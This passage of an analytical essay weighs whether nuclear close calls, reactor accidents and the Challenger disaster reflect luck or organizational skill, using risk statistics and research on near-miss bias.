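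The same argument applies to people who had good reason to be angry or afraid. Kennedy did not retaliate for the lost U-2. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, the year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and came close to a larger war in 2001 and 2002. Lewis and colleagues list both episodes as cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used, but neither government used one. A defender of Tertrais can fairly ask how many such episodes his opponents would need to see before they accepted that restraint was normal.

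If restraint by leaders kept the peace, however, whether that counts as organizational skill depends on who belongs to the organization. If it includes the president and his advisers, their restraint can be called skill, but if it's only the warning centers and bomber crews, we should say the hazard was mild, as Schelling's argument implies. Even if we accept all of Tertrais's evidence, it counts against luck but doesn't show that the military organizations were well run.

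The Cuban crisis is also the hardest case for him, because prudence helps people little when they have the wrong facts. Hellman recounts that most of Kennedy's advisers, and Kennedy himself, at first favored air strikes on the missiles followed by an invasion. Kennedy kept the crisis secret for a week by pressuring newspapers, and in that time he came to prefer a naval blockade. His staff had prepared a second version of his televised speech, announcing that the air strikes had already taken place.

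No one in Washington knew how dangerous an invasion would have been. American planners believed there were 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were actually 40,000. They had also missed the Soviet short-range nuclear weapons on the island, which the local commander, not Moscow, controlled for several days. Robert McNamara, who was secretary of defense during the crisis, learned this at a conference in 1992. He had to grab the table to steady himself, and said there was a 99 percent probability that an invasion would have led to nuclear war. He was expressing shock more than measuring the risk. But responsible people could well have ordered the invasion after careful discussion, and Soviet forces would probably have used nuclear weapons against it.

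Kennedy put the chance of war during the missile crisis at "between one in three and even". *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) raises the possibility that he was too pessimistic. He may also have meant any war with the Soviet Union, not only a nuclear one. Even so, his estimate would need a very large correction to make the danger negligible, given what he did not know. Of all the cases, this is the one where war seems to have been avoided mostly by luck.

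### When an officer disobeys

When an officer prevents a war by ignoring instructions, whether this shows organizational skill depends on what others would have done in his place. According to Katzenstein, Petrov was the only member of his team with a civilian education, which made him less inclined than his colleagues to always obey. The Soviet Union was lucky that he was on duty if his colleagues would have reported the alarm as genuine, but if most of them would have done as he did, the safeguard was reliable, whatever the rules said.

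An organization can take some credit for such a barrier if it selects people for their judgment and gives them room to use it. Petrov's superiors did put him, a specialist in the system's software, at the console. Afterward they reprimanded him, officially for a mistake in the logbook, and he soon left the service. The reprimand gave other officers little encouragement to use their own judgment, and the Soviet military made no effort to preserve whatever skill it had shown by putting him there.

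Freedom to depart from orders can also make war more likely. The Soviet forces that shot down the U-2 over Cuba used their own judgment. Anyone who counts Petrov's independence as a safety feature should also count theirs as a hazard.

The number of times that individuals are supposed to have prevented nuclear war is evidence about how people in their position behave. If five incidents each depended on one officer choosing caution, and officers did so half the time, the chance of caution in all five would be about 3 percent. If they did so 95 percent of the time, it would be about 77 percent. So the more cases Lewis and colleagues find in which one person's caution was decisive, the stronger the evidence that such caution is common, as Tertrais believes. Concluding that we were very lucky would require independent reasons to think the officers were unusually cautious. There is such a reason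 for Petrov, but it's much harder to find one for every officer.

This reasoning applies only to the incidents that human caution stopped. It doesn't apply to the switch at Goldsboro, and it gives little reason to think that careful people would have decided against invading Cuba.

### From close calls to a yearly rate

Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to the toss of a coin, where heads means nuclear war. Starting from 1955, he counted 66 tails in a row. He argues that we can learn more by looking at how the coin landed. If it ever teetered on its edge, as he believes it did in 1962, the coin is less weighted toward tails than the results alone suggest.

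He illustrates the method with Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000. Then a tire burst on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. No Concorde had gone through all four steps before. But Concorde tires had failed at 10 to 100 times the rate of those on ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. Anyone who had used other aircraft to estimate the chances of the last two steps, the fire and the crash, could have seen the danger in advance.

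For nuclear war, the last steps are much harder to estimate. Hellman suggests using war games that ended in nuclear war and cases in which non-nuclear deterrence failed, such as the outbreak of the First World War. But players in a war game know that nobody will die, and the leaders of 1914 did not face nuclear weapons, so he estimates the risk only to the nearest power of ten. He calls 10 percent a year "almost surely too high", because the chance of going 66 years without a nuclear war would then have been about 1 in 1,000. He settles on roughly 1 percent a year, which would give a child born today a less than even chance of living through the next 85 years without a nuclear war.

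The clean record can rule out the high figure but not the low ones, so the lower limit must come from the close calls. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. The following table shows how much the estimated risk depends on how dangerous one thinks that crisis was, assuming a similar crisis occurs every 66 years and ignoring every other route to war.

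| Chance that the Cuban crisis would end in nuclear war | Annual risk from such crises | Chance of at least one such war in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 53% |
| 33% | 0.5% | 40% |
| 10% | 0.15% | 14% |
| 1% | 0.015% | 1.5% |

Accepting Kennedy's odds gives a risk close to Hellman's figure. If Kennedy and Khrushchev would instead have stopped short of war 99 times out of 100, the same history gives a risk about one-fiftieth of that in the first row. The assumption of one crisis every 66 years is also shaky, because it rests on a single example.

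Baum and colleagues have the largest collection of evidence but are the most reluctant to use it. They describe 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and list 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War. They decline to calculate a probability because they would need to know how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about that. They cite Lewis and colleagues on one side and Tertrais on the other.

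They had good reason to stop there, because the record is consistent with very different levels of risk. If the other 59 incidents had an average chance of 0.1 percent of ending in nuclear war, the risk over roughly 70 years was a little under 0.1 percent a year. If the average was 1 percent, the risk was about 0.8 percent a year, close to Hellman's estimate. The chance of avoiding nuclear war in all 59 was 94 percent in the first case and 55 percent in the second. Only an average of around 5 percent or more starts to conflict with the record.

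The estimates also differ because they measure different things. Hellman's 1 percent covers every way deterrence could fail, including a deliberate attack, so the risk of accidental war must be lower. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's 2013 model covers only inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. Baum and colleagues note that most earlier models also dealt with particular scenarios. An estimate for one scenario can be much smaller than an estimate for all of them without contradicting it.

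### Does the old record still apply?

The strongest evidence of safety in the Soviet record is the practice of waiting for nuclear explosions before firing back, but Russia has since cast some doubt on whether it still does this. The 2020 nuclear doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if Russia received reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way, and in 2024 the government widened this to include a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig reads this as a clear sign that Russia might launch on warning alone. He also thinks the statement may be meant to keep enemies guessing, and that the basic procedure has probably stayed the same because the reasons for it have not changed. If the procedure has changed, the most important barrier between a false alarm like the one in 1983 and a launch would be gone.

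The United States and Russia still keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, so each country's experience with false alarms remains relevant to the other. Other conditions have changed more than the alert level. In *Surviving the Unmanageable*, Wheeler and Williams argue that Cold War methods of crisis management can no longer be relied on, because there are now more rivals, more kinds of weapons and faster changes in technology. Katzenstein adds that China is moving away from a minimal nuclear force and that memories of Hiroshima and Cuba are fading. If Kennedy was careful partly because he feared losing control, the fading of those memories may matter as much as the change in China's forces.

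Two incidents also suggest that ordinary handling of the weapons did not improve steadily with experience. In August 2007 an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles, apparently without the crew's knowledge. In February 2009 a British and a French submarine, both carrying nuclear weapons, collided in the Atlantic. Neither incident came close to starting a war, but the organizations involved had decades of practice.

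The Cold War record is even weaker evidence about newer nuclear powers. India and Pakistan have different warning systems and chains of command from the Cold War powers, and very little distance between them. They have been openly nuclear-armed rivals since 1998. At the usual 5 percent significance level, 28 years without a nuclear war rule out only an annual risk above about 10 percent.

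## What does the operating record of nuclear reactors show?

Nuclear reactors are a better test of these ideas than nuclear weapons because some of the feared catastrophes have happened. The record can therefore support an estimate of the risk of a meltdown, whereas it gives only an upper bound on the risk of nuclear war. Exposure is also easier to count, in reactor-years, each of which is one reactor operating for one year. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025) puts the worldwide total at 20,163 reactor-years by the end of 2024. GRS, a German nuclear safety organization, counts 415 reactors now in operation, so the total should be approaching 21,000. American regulators also calculate how likely each serious near miss at a reactor was to end in a damaged core, while experts on nuclear war still disagree about how close past incidents came to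 causing one.

### Counting meltdowns

*Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, a page by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, lists Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011 as the three significant accidents at nuclear power plants. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, bringing the total to five wrecked cores. The page also mentions a partial melt at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989 and about ten other core melts, mostly in military or experimental reactors. Dividing the 20,163 reactor-years by different counts of these events gives the following frequencies.

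| What to count | Number | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with a large release of radiation (Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Those two and Three Mile Island | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Those three and Greifswald | 4 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Reactors wrecked in the three main accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Those five and Greifswald | 6 | 1 in 3,400 |

Counting accidents is the right way to estimate how often to expect one somewhere in the world, but checking an engineer's claim about the risk at a single reactor requires counting the reactors that melted down. The three at Fukushima shared a site and a cause, though, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated meltdowns would.

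Published estimates differ even more. IMechE, Britain's professional body for mechanical engineers, estimated one meltdown per 4,600 reactor-years or so by counting Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Windscale over 14,000 reactor-years. But Windscale was a military reactor that made plutonium, while the 14,000 reactor-years came only from civil power reactors. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on military and civil nuclear accidents, counts 11 meltdowns in 14,400 reactor-years, or one per 1,300. Eleven is about twice the number of power reactors in the table, so the count presumably includes experimental or military reactors. Counting accidents at such reactors without counting their years of operation overstates the meltdown rate for power reactors.

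Defenders of nuclear power may instead be tempted to leave accidents out. The World Nuclear Association points out that until 2011 Three Mile Island was the only core melt in a reactor that met American safety criteria. An analyst can reasonably treat Chernobyl separately because its reactor had no containment building, but must then also leave out all the years in which similar reactors ran without an accident. It is unreasonable to decide which designs count after seeing which ones melted, because every accident has something unusual about it, and an analyst who excludes accidents on that ground can always produce a clean record.

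Three accidents are also too few for a precise estimate. They are compatible with any rate between about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor-year, using the usual 5 percent standard at each end. At the middle estimate of 1 in 6,700, the 415 reactors now running would have a 46 percent chance of at least one core-melt accident in the next ten years.

The answer changes again if "catastrophe" means mass death from radiation. The World Nuclear Association says that Three Mile Island harmed nobody's health and that no one died of radiation at Fukushima, while Chernobyl killed 30 people within three months and had significant later health effects. It attributes the limited harm partly to physics, because tests showed that less radioactivity escapes from molten fuel than engineers had first assumed. To that extent, plant managers can't take credit for the limited harm, because the hazard was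 milder than people feared.

### The calculated risk

Engineers usually estimate a plant's risk by probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of power from the grid, and estimate how often each happens. For each event, they draw a tree that branches according to whether each safety system works, and they estimate the probability of each branch from the failure rates of the system's pumps, valves and operators. Multiplying the starting event's frequency by the probabilities along a path through the tree gives the frequency of that sequence. Adding up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in a damaged core gives the plant's core damage frequency.

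After a large leak of cooling water, a reactor's emergency pumps eventually have to draw water from a sump at the bottom of the containment building. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) standard model of Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, put the frequency of a large leak at 5 in a million per year and the chance of a failed sump at 5 in 100,000, according to the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005). Multiplying the two gives a frequency of once in 4 billion years for a large leak followed by a failed sump.

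The World Nuclear Association reports that the NRC requires reactor designs to have a calculated core damage frequency no higher than 1 in 10,000 per year. It puts the best plants now operating at about 1 in a million and those likely to be built in the next decade at almost 1 in 10 million. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gives estimates from the early 2000s that range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50,000.

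The world's record is consistent with the NRC's requirement. If every reactor had run a risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least three accidents by the end of 2024 would have been about 33 percent. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been roughly 1 in 850, so the world's reactors were almost certainly not that safe on average. The best reactors may have been that safe, because a few bad plants can account for most of the risk in a group.

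*General Conclusions* finds a much larger discrepancy. It compares its 1 in 1,300 with calculated values of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 and concludes that the calculations are too low by a factor of 10 to 100. Counting only the five power reactors reduces the gap to a factor of 2.5 to 25. Part of the remaining gap may be due to accident causes that the calculations leave out. A 2001 NRC staff assessment, quoted by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, excluded "external events" from the baseline risk for Davis-Besse, a category that normally includes earthquakes and floods. The operating record includes Fukushima, where flooding led to the accident, so it will show a higher rate than a calculation that excludes floods.

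### The American record since 1979

The United States has the most operating experience of any country, 4,973 reactor-years by the IAEA's count. Roughly 4,500 of those came after Three Mile Island, and no American power reactor has melted down since. By the rule of three, that record rules out only meltdown rates above about 7 per 10,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 1,500. That is nearly seven times the NRC's limit of 1 in 10,000, so the record is too short to confirm that American plants meet it. Confirming it would take 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, and the 94 American reactors would need about another 270 years to accumulate the rest. The record is even less useful for testing the stronger claims, since 4,500 reactor-years without a meltdown are only 1.5 times as likely at a true rate of 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in 10,000.

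Starting the count in 1979 also makes the industry's record look better, because the count begins just after Three Mile Island, the one accident that would have spoiled it. That starting point could be justified if the accident led to real changes in equipment and training, but this would take evidence about those changes. With Three Mile Island included, the American frequency is one meltdown in about 5,000 reactor-years, close to the world's.

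### The warning from 1977

A similar event preceded the Three Mile Island accident. On September 24, 1977, a false signal at Davis-Besse closed a valve and cut off water to one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* describes what followed. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Within six minutes after the operator shut down the reactor, the remaining water reached its boiling point. The operator took about 25 minutes to realize that the valve was open and close another valve behind it.

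Meanwhile the operators had turned off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. They judged how much water was in the system by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling pipes, and that level was high. But steam forming elsewhere in the system can push water into the pressurizer, so the level can rise while the reactor is running short of water.

Bert Dunn, who managed emergency cooling analysis at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's designer, understood what had happened. In February 1978 he wrote a memo, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, to the company's licensing manager and copied it to ten other people. Dunn called it fortunate that the reactor had been at extremely low power with almost fresh fuel. At full power, with fuel that had been used longer, he thought it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been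 uncovered. He blamed the company for not giving operators enough information and proposed a rule for when they could safely turn off the pumps.

By March 28, 1979, no such rule had reached the operators at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same company. There, too, the steam generators lost their water supply, the relief valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps when they saw a high pressurizer level. This time the reactor was near full power, and about half of the core melted. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the two events began almost identically.

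The operators at Davis-Besse eventually found the open valve, but Dunn saw that low power had given them the time to do it, and that the next plant might not be at low power. The outcome was clearly a case of luck, though one could have counted it as a successful recovery. The event is also unusually good evidence about the organization, since one of its own experts had identified the danger and proposed a remedy more than a year before the accident.

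### Scoring near misses

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor program, which began in 1979, applies probabilistic risk assessment to events that have already happened. As the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains, its staff screen the event reports that plants must submit and analyze the more serious ones. There are two kinds of calculation:

- If something happened that could start an accident, such as a loss of power from the grid, the staff calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given the equipment that failed with it. This is the escalation probability of the near miss.
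- If safety equipment was broken but nothing called on it, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage while the fault lasted. A broken backup generator matters more if it stays broken for a year than for an afternoon.

An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, although the threshold is higher for some events that could start an accident. It is an "important" precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a "significant" one at 1 in 1,000.

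Davis-Besse had a significant precursor in 2002. During an inspection that February, workers found that water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and corroded a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining held in the pressurized water over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The leak had probably gone on for six to eight years. Later that year, the company found that loose paint and debris could have blocked the sump in an emergency, and that even small amounts of debris would probably have wrecked the high-pressure emergency pumps. Both problems dated from the plant's construction.

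On their own, the sump and pump problems did not look serious. The NRC calculated that the pumps added a risk of a few in a million and the sump no more than about 5 in 100,000, because neither problem matters unless a large amount of water escapes. But the corroded lid made such a leak far more likely. For the year before the discovery, the analysts put the chance of a large leak at about 3 in 100, the chance of the sump failing at 1 in 5, and the chance that operators could not compensate at 4 in 5. Multiplying these gives about 5 in 1,000 for a sequence that was a once-in-4-billion-years event under the standard model. Adding the other sequences brought the total to 6 in 1,000.

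If each of the roughly 100 American reactors had only just met the 1 in 10,000 limit, their combined risk for a year would have been about 1 in 100. Davis-Besse alone added more than half that amount.

The estimate of 6 in 1,000 is uncertain. The analysts had to ask experts how large the cavity might have been a year earlier, and different assumptions about the sump moved the result from several in 1,000 to several in 100. Some of their choices may have made the estimate too high. For example, they left out the chance that operators would improvise a new water supply, because nobody had trained for it. Still, a rough number with its assumptions written down is much more useful than arguing over whether the plant had a narrow escape, because other engineers can challenge a specific assumption, such as the 1 in 5 figure for the sump, whatever their general view of nuclear power.

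### When the calculation is wrong

In November 2001, three months before the cavity was found, NRC staff estimated that suspected cracks at Davis-Besse added a risk of between 1 in a million and 1.3 in 10,000 per year, according to the assessment quoted by NIRS. They called the increase small. The later figure of 6 in 1,000 is about 46 times the top of that range. The staff's arithmetic may have been correct, but they calculated the risk for a plant with a sound lid and a working sump, and Davis-Besse had neither.

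Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for errors like this. A report that calculates the probability of a catastrophe gives only the probability if its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument being sound. The probability we want is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe, making the overall probability about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

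The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish flaws in the underlying theory, in the model built from it and in the calculations. The error at Davis-Besse in 2001 was in the model. Simple mistakes are also common. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results, and NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

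The correction matters most when the calculated risk is very low. A new reactor might have a calculated risk of 1 in 10 million per year. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 1 in 10,000, the overall risk is about 1 in 900,000, or 11 times the calculated figure. Improving the design until the calculation gives 1 in 100 million would barely change the overall risk. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong, so the engineers would do better to look for mistakes in the model.

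One objection is that a mistake could just as easily make the true risk lower than calculated. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but a calculated risk of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, and it can be too low by far more. The objection is stronger for a reactor with a calculated risk of 1 in 10,000, where cautious assumptions could well have made the result too high.

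Another objection is that the exercise is hopeless because nobody can eliminate the chance of error. One reply is that a second, independent argument can reduce that chance. For reactors, the operating record is a good candidate for this second argument because it does not depend on anyone having foreseen blocked sumps or corroded lids. It limits how dangerous existing reactors could be on average, even if the calculations are badly wrong. But the record is far too short, at about 20,000 reactor-years, to confirm a risk of 1 in a million, and a new design starts with no record of its own.

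### Have reactors become safer?

If operators and regulators learn from experience, the risk should fall over time, and an average over 70 years will overstate today's risk. Visualizing Energy reports that the frequency of core damage in the United States fell by a factor of five between 1992 and 2005. No American power reactor melted in those years, so this must be the calculated frequency. The fall may well be real, but it depends on the same kind of model that missed the problems at Davis-Besse. Visualizing Energy also cites an assessment that Fukushima raised estimates of near-term risk enough to cancel out the reductions from 30 years of safety improvements.

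Meltdowns are too rare to show whether the risk has changed. The IAEA's yearly counts of operating reactors suggest that half of the world's 20,163 reactor-years had accumulated by around 2000. Two of the three main accidents happened before then, but there would have been a 50 percent chance of at least two falling in the first half even if the risk had never changed. Counting wrecked reactors instead of accidents reverses the apparent trend, with two in the first half and three in the second.

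Splitting the record after 1986 gives more support to the idea that the industry learned. Two accidents fall in the first fifth of the reactor-years and only one in the remaining four-fifths. If the risk never changed, the chance of at least two of the three falling in the first fifth would be about 10 percent, which is suggestive. But 1986 is the obvious place to split the record only because Chernobyl happened that year, and an analyst who chooses the date after seeing the accidents will tend to find a trend.

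Precursors are common enough to give a better test. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 10 in 2024 and 74 in the decade from 2015, the lowest total for any ten years since the program began. The slight fall in the number of American reactors explains little of this long decline. The decline is reasonable evidence that serious equipment failures have become less frequent, and unlike a clean record, it reflects something plant operators largely control.

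Within the last decade, however, the overall rate showed no significant trend. The absence of a significant increase does not justify Hunter's inference that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight are effective, because the rate could have stayed steady even if those efforts made no difference to it. With only about seven precursors a year, a moderate rise could also go undetected.

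The number of precursors is also a poor guide to the total risk. Two of the 74 accounted for about 65 percent of it, and both began with a loss of power from the grid. When that happens, a plant relies on its emergency diesel generators to run the cooling pumps. Hunter counts 16 precursors involving failures of these generators in the most recent three years, which ties the highest three-year total in the program's history. The increase is not statistically significant, but the generators are the most important barrier in the kind of event that accounted for most of the recent risk.

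## Why do people treat near misses as successes?

Most people judge a near miss by how it ended, so they often treat it as a success and feel safer after it, a tendency known as near-miss bias. American nuclear regulators instead judge a near miss at a reactor by calculating how it could have ended. If the people who run a dangerous system have near-miss bias, each lucky escape will make them more confident, so their confidence will be poor evidence of their skill.

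Much of the research comes from Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University's business school, and their co-authors. They use "near miss" only for events in which chance helped avert a failure, not for cases where a barrier worked as designed.

### Judging a manager by the outcome

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a fictional space mission. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen later described the story in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), an article for business readers. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. Each participant read one of three endings:

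- The spacecraft launched and sent back its data without trouble.
- The flaw caused a problem after launch, but the sun happened to be in a position that let the spacecraft keep transmitting.
- The flaw caused the same problem, the sun was in the wrong position, and the spacecraft was lost.

Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, but their ratings after the failure were significantly different. The manager had made the same decisions in every version, and only the position of the sun separated the near miss from the failure, so the manager deserved the same rating in those two versions. A careful rater might even have rated the manager lower after the near miss than after the success, because the near miss proved that the neglected flaw was real.

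Treating near misses as successes is a case of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result is no evidence of the decision's quality. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decides that a 55-year-old man with chest pain should have a bypass operation. The operation would add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The average rating was 0.85 if the patient survived and −0.05 if he died.

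A death might be a reason to suspect poor judgment if a real doctor could have known something that the story left out. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with 40 people and simple bets. They told the participants that a fair roulette wheel decided the result and that the man choosing knew no more than they did. He could take $200 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $300. Participants rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30.

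| His choice | What happened | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| The certain $200 | The gamble would have paid $300 | 9.3 |
| The certain $200 | The gamble would have paid nothing | 15.1 |

The last two rows show that people thought less of the cautious choice when caution turned out to be unnecessary. This matters for safety because a manager who postpones a launch that would have gone well can expect to be judged the same way.

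People can judge decisions by their outcomes even when they think they shouldn't. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the medical experiment whether they ought to take outcomes into account. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias. The bias was far from universal, though. When students rated the same decision once with a good outcome and once with a bad one, they rated it higher with the good outcome in 44 percent of the pairs and equally in 46 percent. Some students said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

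Baron and Hershey suggest several reasons why people judge decisions by their results. The habit is useful when we know little else, and people may carry it over to cases where they know everything relevant. A death on the operating table also draws attention to the arguments against operating. They tested this second explanation by asking 41 people how important each argument was, and found support for it when a doctor had chosen surgery but not when the patient had. People may also treat luck as a personal quality, as if some people's decisions could account for events that nobody can foresee.

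That last suggestion fits a more recent finding about gamblers. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses* reports experiments in which 51 people and then another 104 played a wheel-of-fortune game. When the wheel stopped close to a large penalty, they rated themselves luckier, although they had neither won nor lost anything. Someone can therefore recognize that chance prevented a disaster and still find the experience reassuring.

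### Feeling safer at the same calculated risk

Dillon and Tinsley also tested whether near misses change what people do. They had participants operate a simulated Mars rover and decide each day whether to drive. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen report that on the second day the forecast gave a 95 percent chance of a severe sandstorm, and that driving through one carried a 40 percent chance of catastrophic wheel failure. Driving that day therefore carried about a 38 percent chance of catastrophic failure.

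Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on wheel failures but added a final paragraph for half of them, which said that the rover had come through earlier sandstorms unharmed. Three quarters of this near-miss group chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of the others. Both groups said they knew the chance of failure in a storm was 40 percent.

Dillon and Tinsley explain the difference by separating calculated risk from felt risk. Calculated risk is the probability of failure a person would work out from the data. Felt risk is how dangerous the situation seems. The near-miss group felt less at risk but did not necessarily think failure was less likely. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that calculated risk comes from applying rules, such as multiplying two percentages, while felt risk comes from association. Someone who has heard of storms that did no damage starts to associate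 storms with safety, even if the percentages haven't changed.

If that's right, giving people accurate probabilities won't be enough to correct the bias. An organization could keep an accurate figure in its risk assessment while its managers gradually stopped worrying about the risk.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found a similar pattern in choices that ordinary people face. In one study, members of the general public who read about earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance, and so were professional risk experts, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. In another study, about whether to evacuate before a hurricane, near-miss information had a strong effect even when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.

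People can overlook their own precautions in the same way. In a simulation of hurricane preparation, players decided how much to spend on protection mainly by looking at their past losses, without accounting for how much their earlier spending had reduced them. Players who protected themselves well would therefore see little damage and might conclude that the hazard was mild and that they did not need protection. Unlike the rover's operators, who mistook luck for safety, these players would be overlooking their own skill.

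AIHA's article on near misses compares such reasoning to the joke about a man who snaps his fingers to keep elephants away. Most people have never had a serious accident, so they find it natural to conclude that the danger, like the elephants, doesn't exist and that precautions are pointless. The article argues that most people see near misses as false alarms until something bad happens.

### Disasters that almost happened

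Some near misses frighten people. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes two ways of seeing them. People see a resilient near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and a vulnerable near miss as a disaster that almost occurred. Residents are likely to take the resilient view if a hurricane leaves their street untouched, but they may take the vulnerable view if it drops a tree on a car that someone had just left.

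After a resilient near miss, meaning one they saw as a disaster avoided, people underestimated the danger of the next hazard and took fewer precautions. Seeing the event as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and led people to take more precautions. Tinsley and colleagues found this pattern in decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, among people with different amounts of real expertise.

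Dillon's *Close encounters* argues that near misses mainly change how bad people expect a disaster to be, and do not change how likely they think it is. In a later experiment on hurricanes, people who had escaped without visible damage became more optimistic in general, though their appetite for risk did not change. This optimism helped explain why they took fewer precautions.

Whether someone sees a near miss as a success or a sign of vulnerability depends on the person as well as the event. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* (2017) presents a questionnaire that measures how inclined a person is to see near misses as signs of vulnerability. Its ten questions worked best out of 21 tried on 298 people recruited online. The scores helped to predict how people would respond to a near-miss disaster story. An organization's reaction to a near miss may therefore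 depend on who is in charge that day. Dillon notes that nobody knows which view tends to prevail when people with different views decide together.

### O-rings and foam

Each of NASA's two fatal shuttle accidents followed a series of near misses of the same kind. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its booster rockets. The rubber stiffened in the cold, and hot gas burned through a joint in the right booster.

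Gas had damaged or leaked past O-rings in these joints on seven of the 24 earlier flights. On one flight, it had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of the ring's radius. A test had shown that a ring failed only if it was cut three times as deep, so officials said there was a "safety factor of three". Feynman, who compared such reasoning to Russian roulette, objected that engineers had not designed the rings to erode at all. Any erosion meant that they did not understand something that was happening, and they had no grounds for assuming that it would stop at a third next time.

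The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. In the discussion that followed, people compared the flights that had O-ring damage. Some of those had launched in warm weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much.

But they had left out the undamaged flights. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63 degrees or lower, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. Taking the near misses seriously was therefore not enough, because the link to temperature became clear only when the damaged flights were compared with the undamaged ones.

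In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA had come to accept the damage. She called the process the normalization of deviance, and traced the same steps through flight after flight:

1. A shuttle came back with damage that the design did not allow for.
2. Engineers and managers officially recognized that the risk might be higher than they had thought.
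3. They studied the damage and found reasons to think it was tolerable.
4. They formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again.

Damage that would once have been alarming then became expected, and the next problem had to be worse to attract attention. Vaughan found that managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with lives. Her account is in one respect more disturbing than the laboratory studies, because the people at NASA did investigate their near misses. Each successful flight seemed to confirm the last analysis and made the next exception easier to justify.

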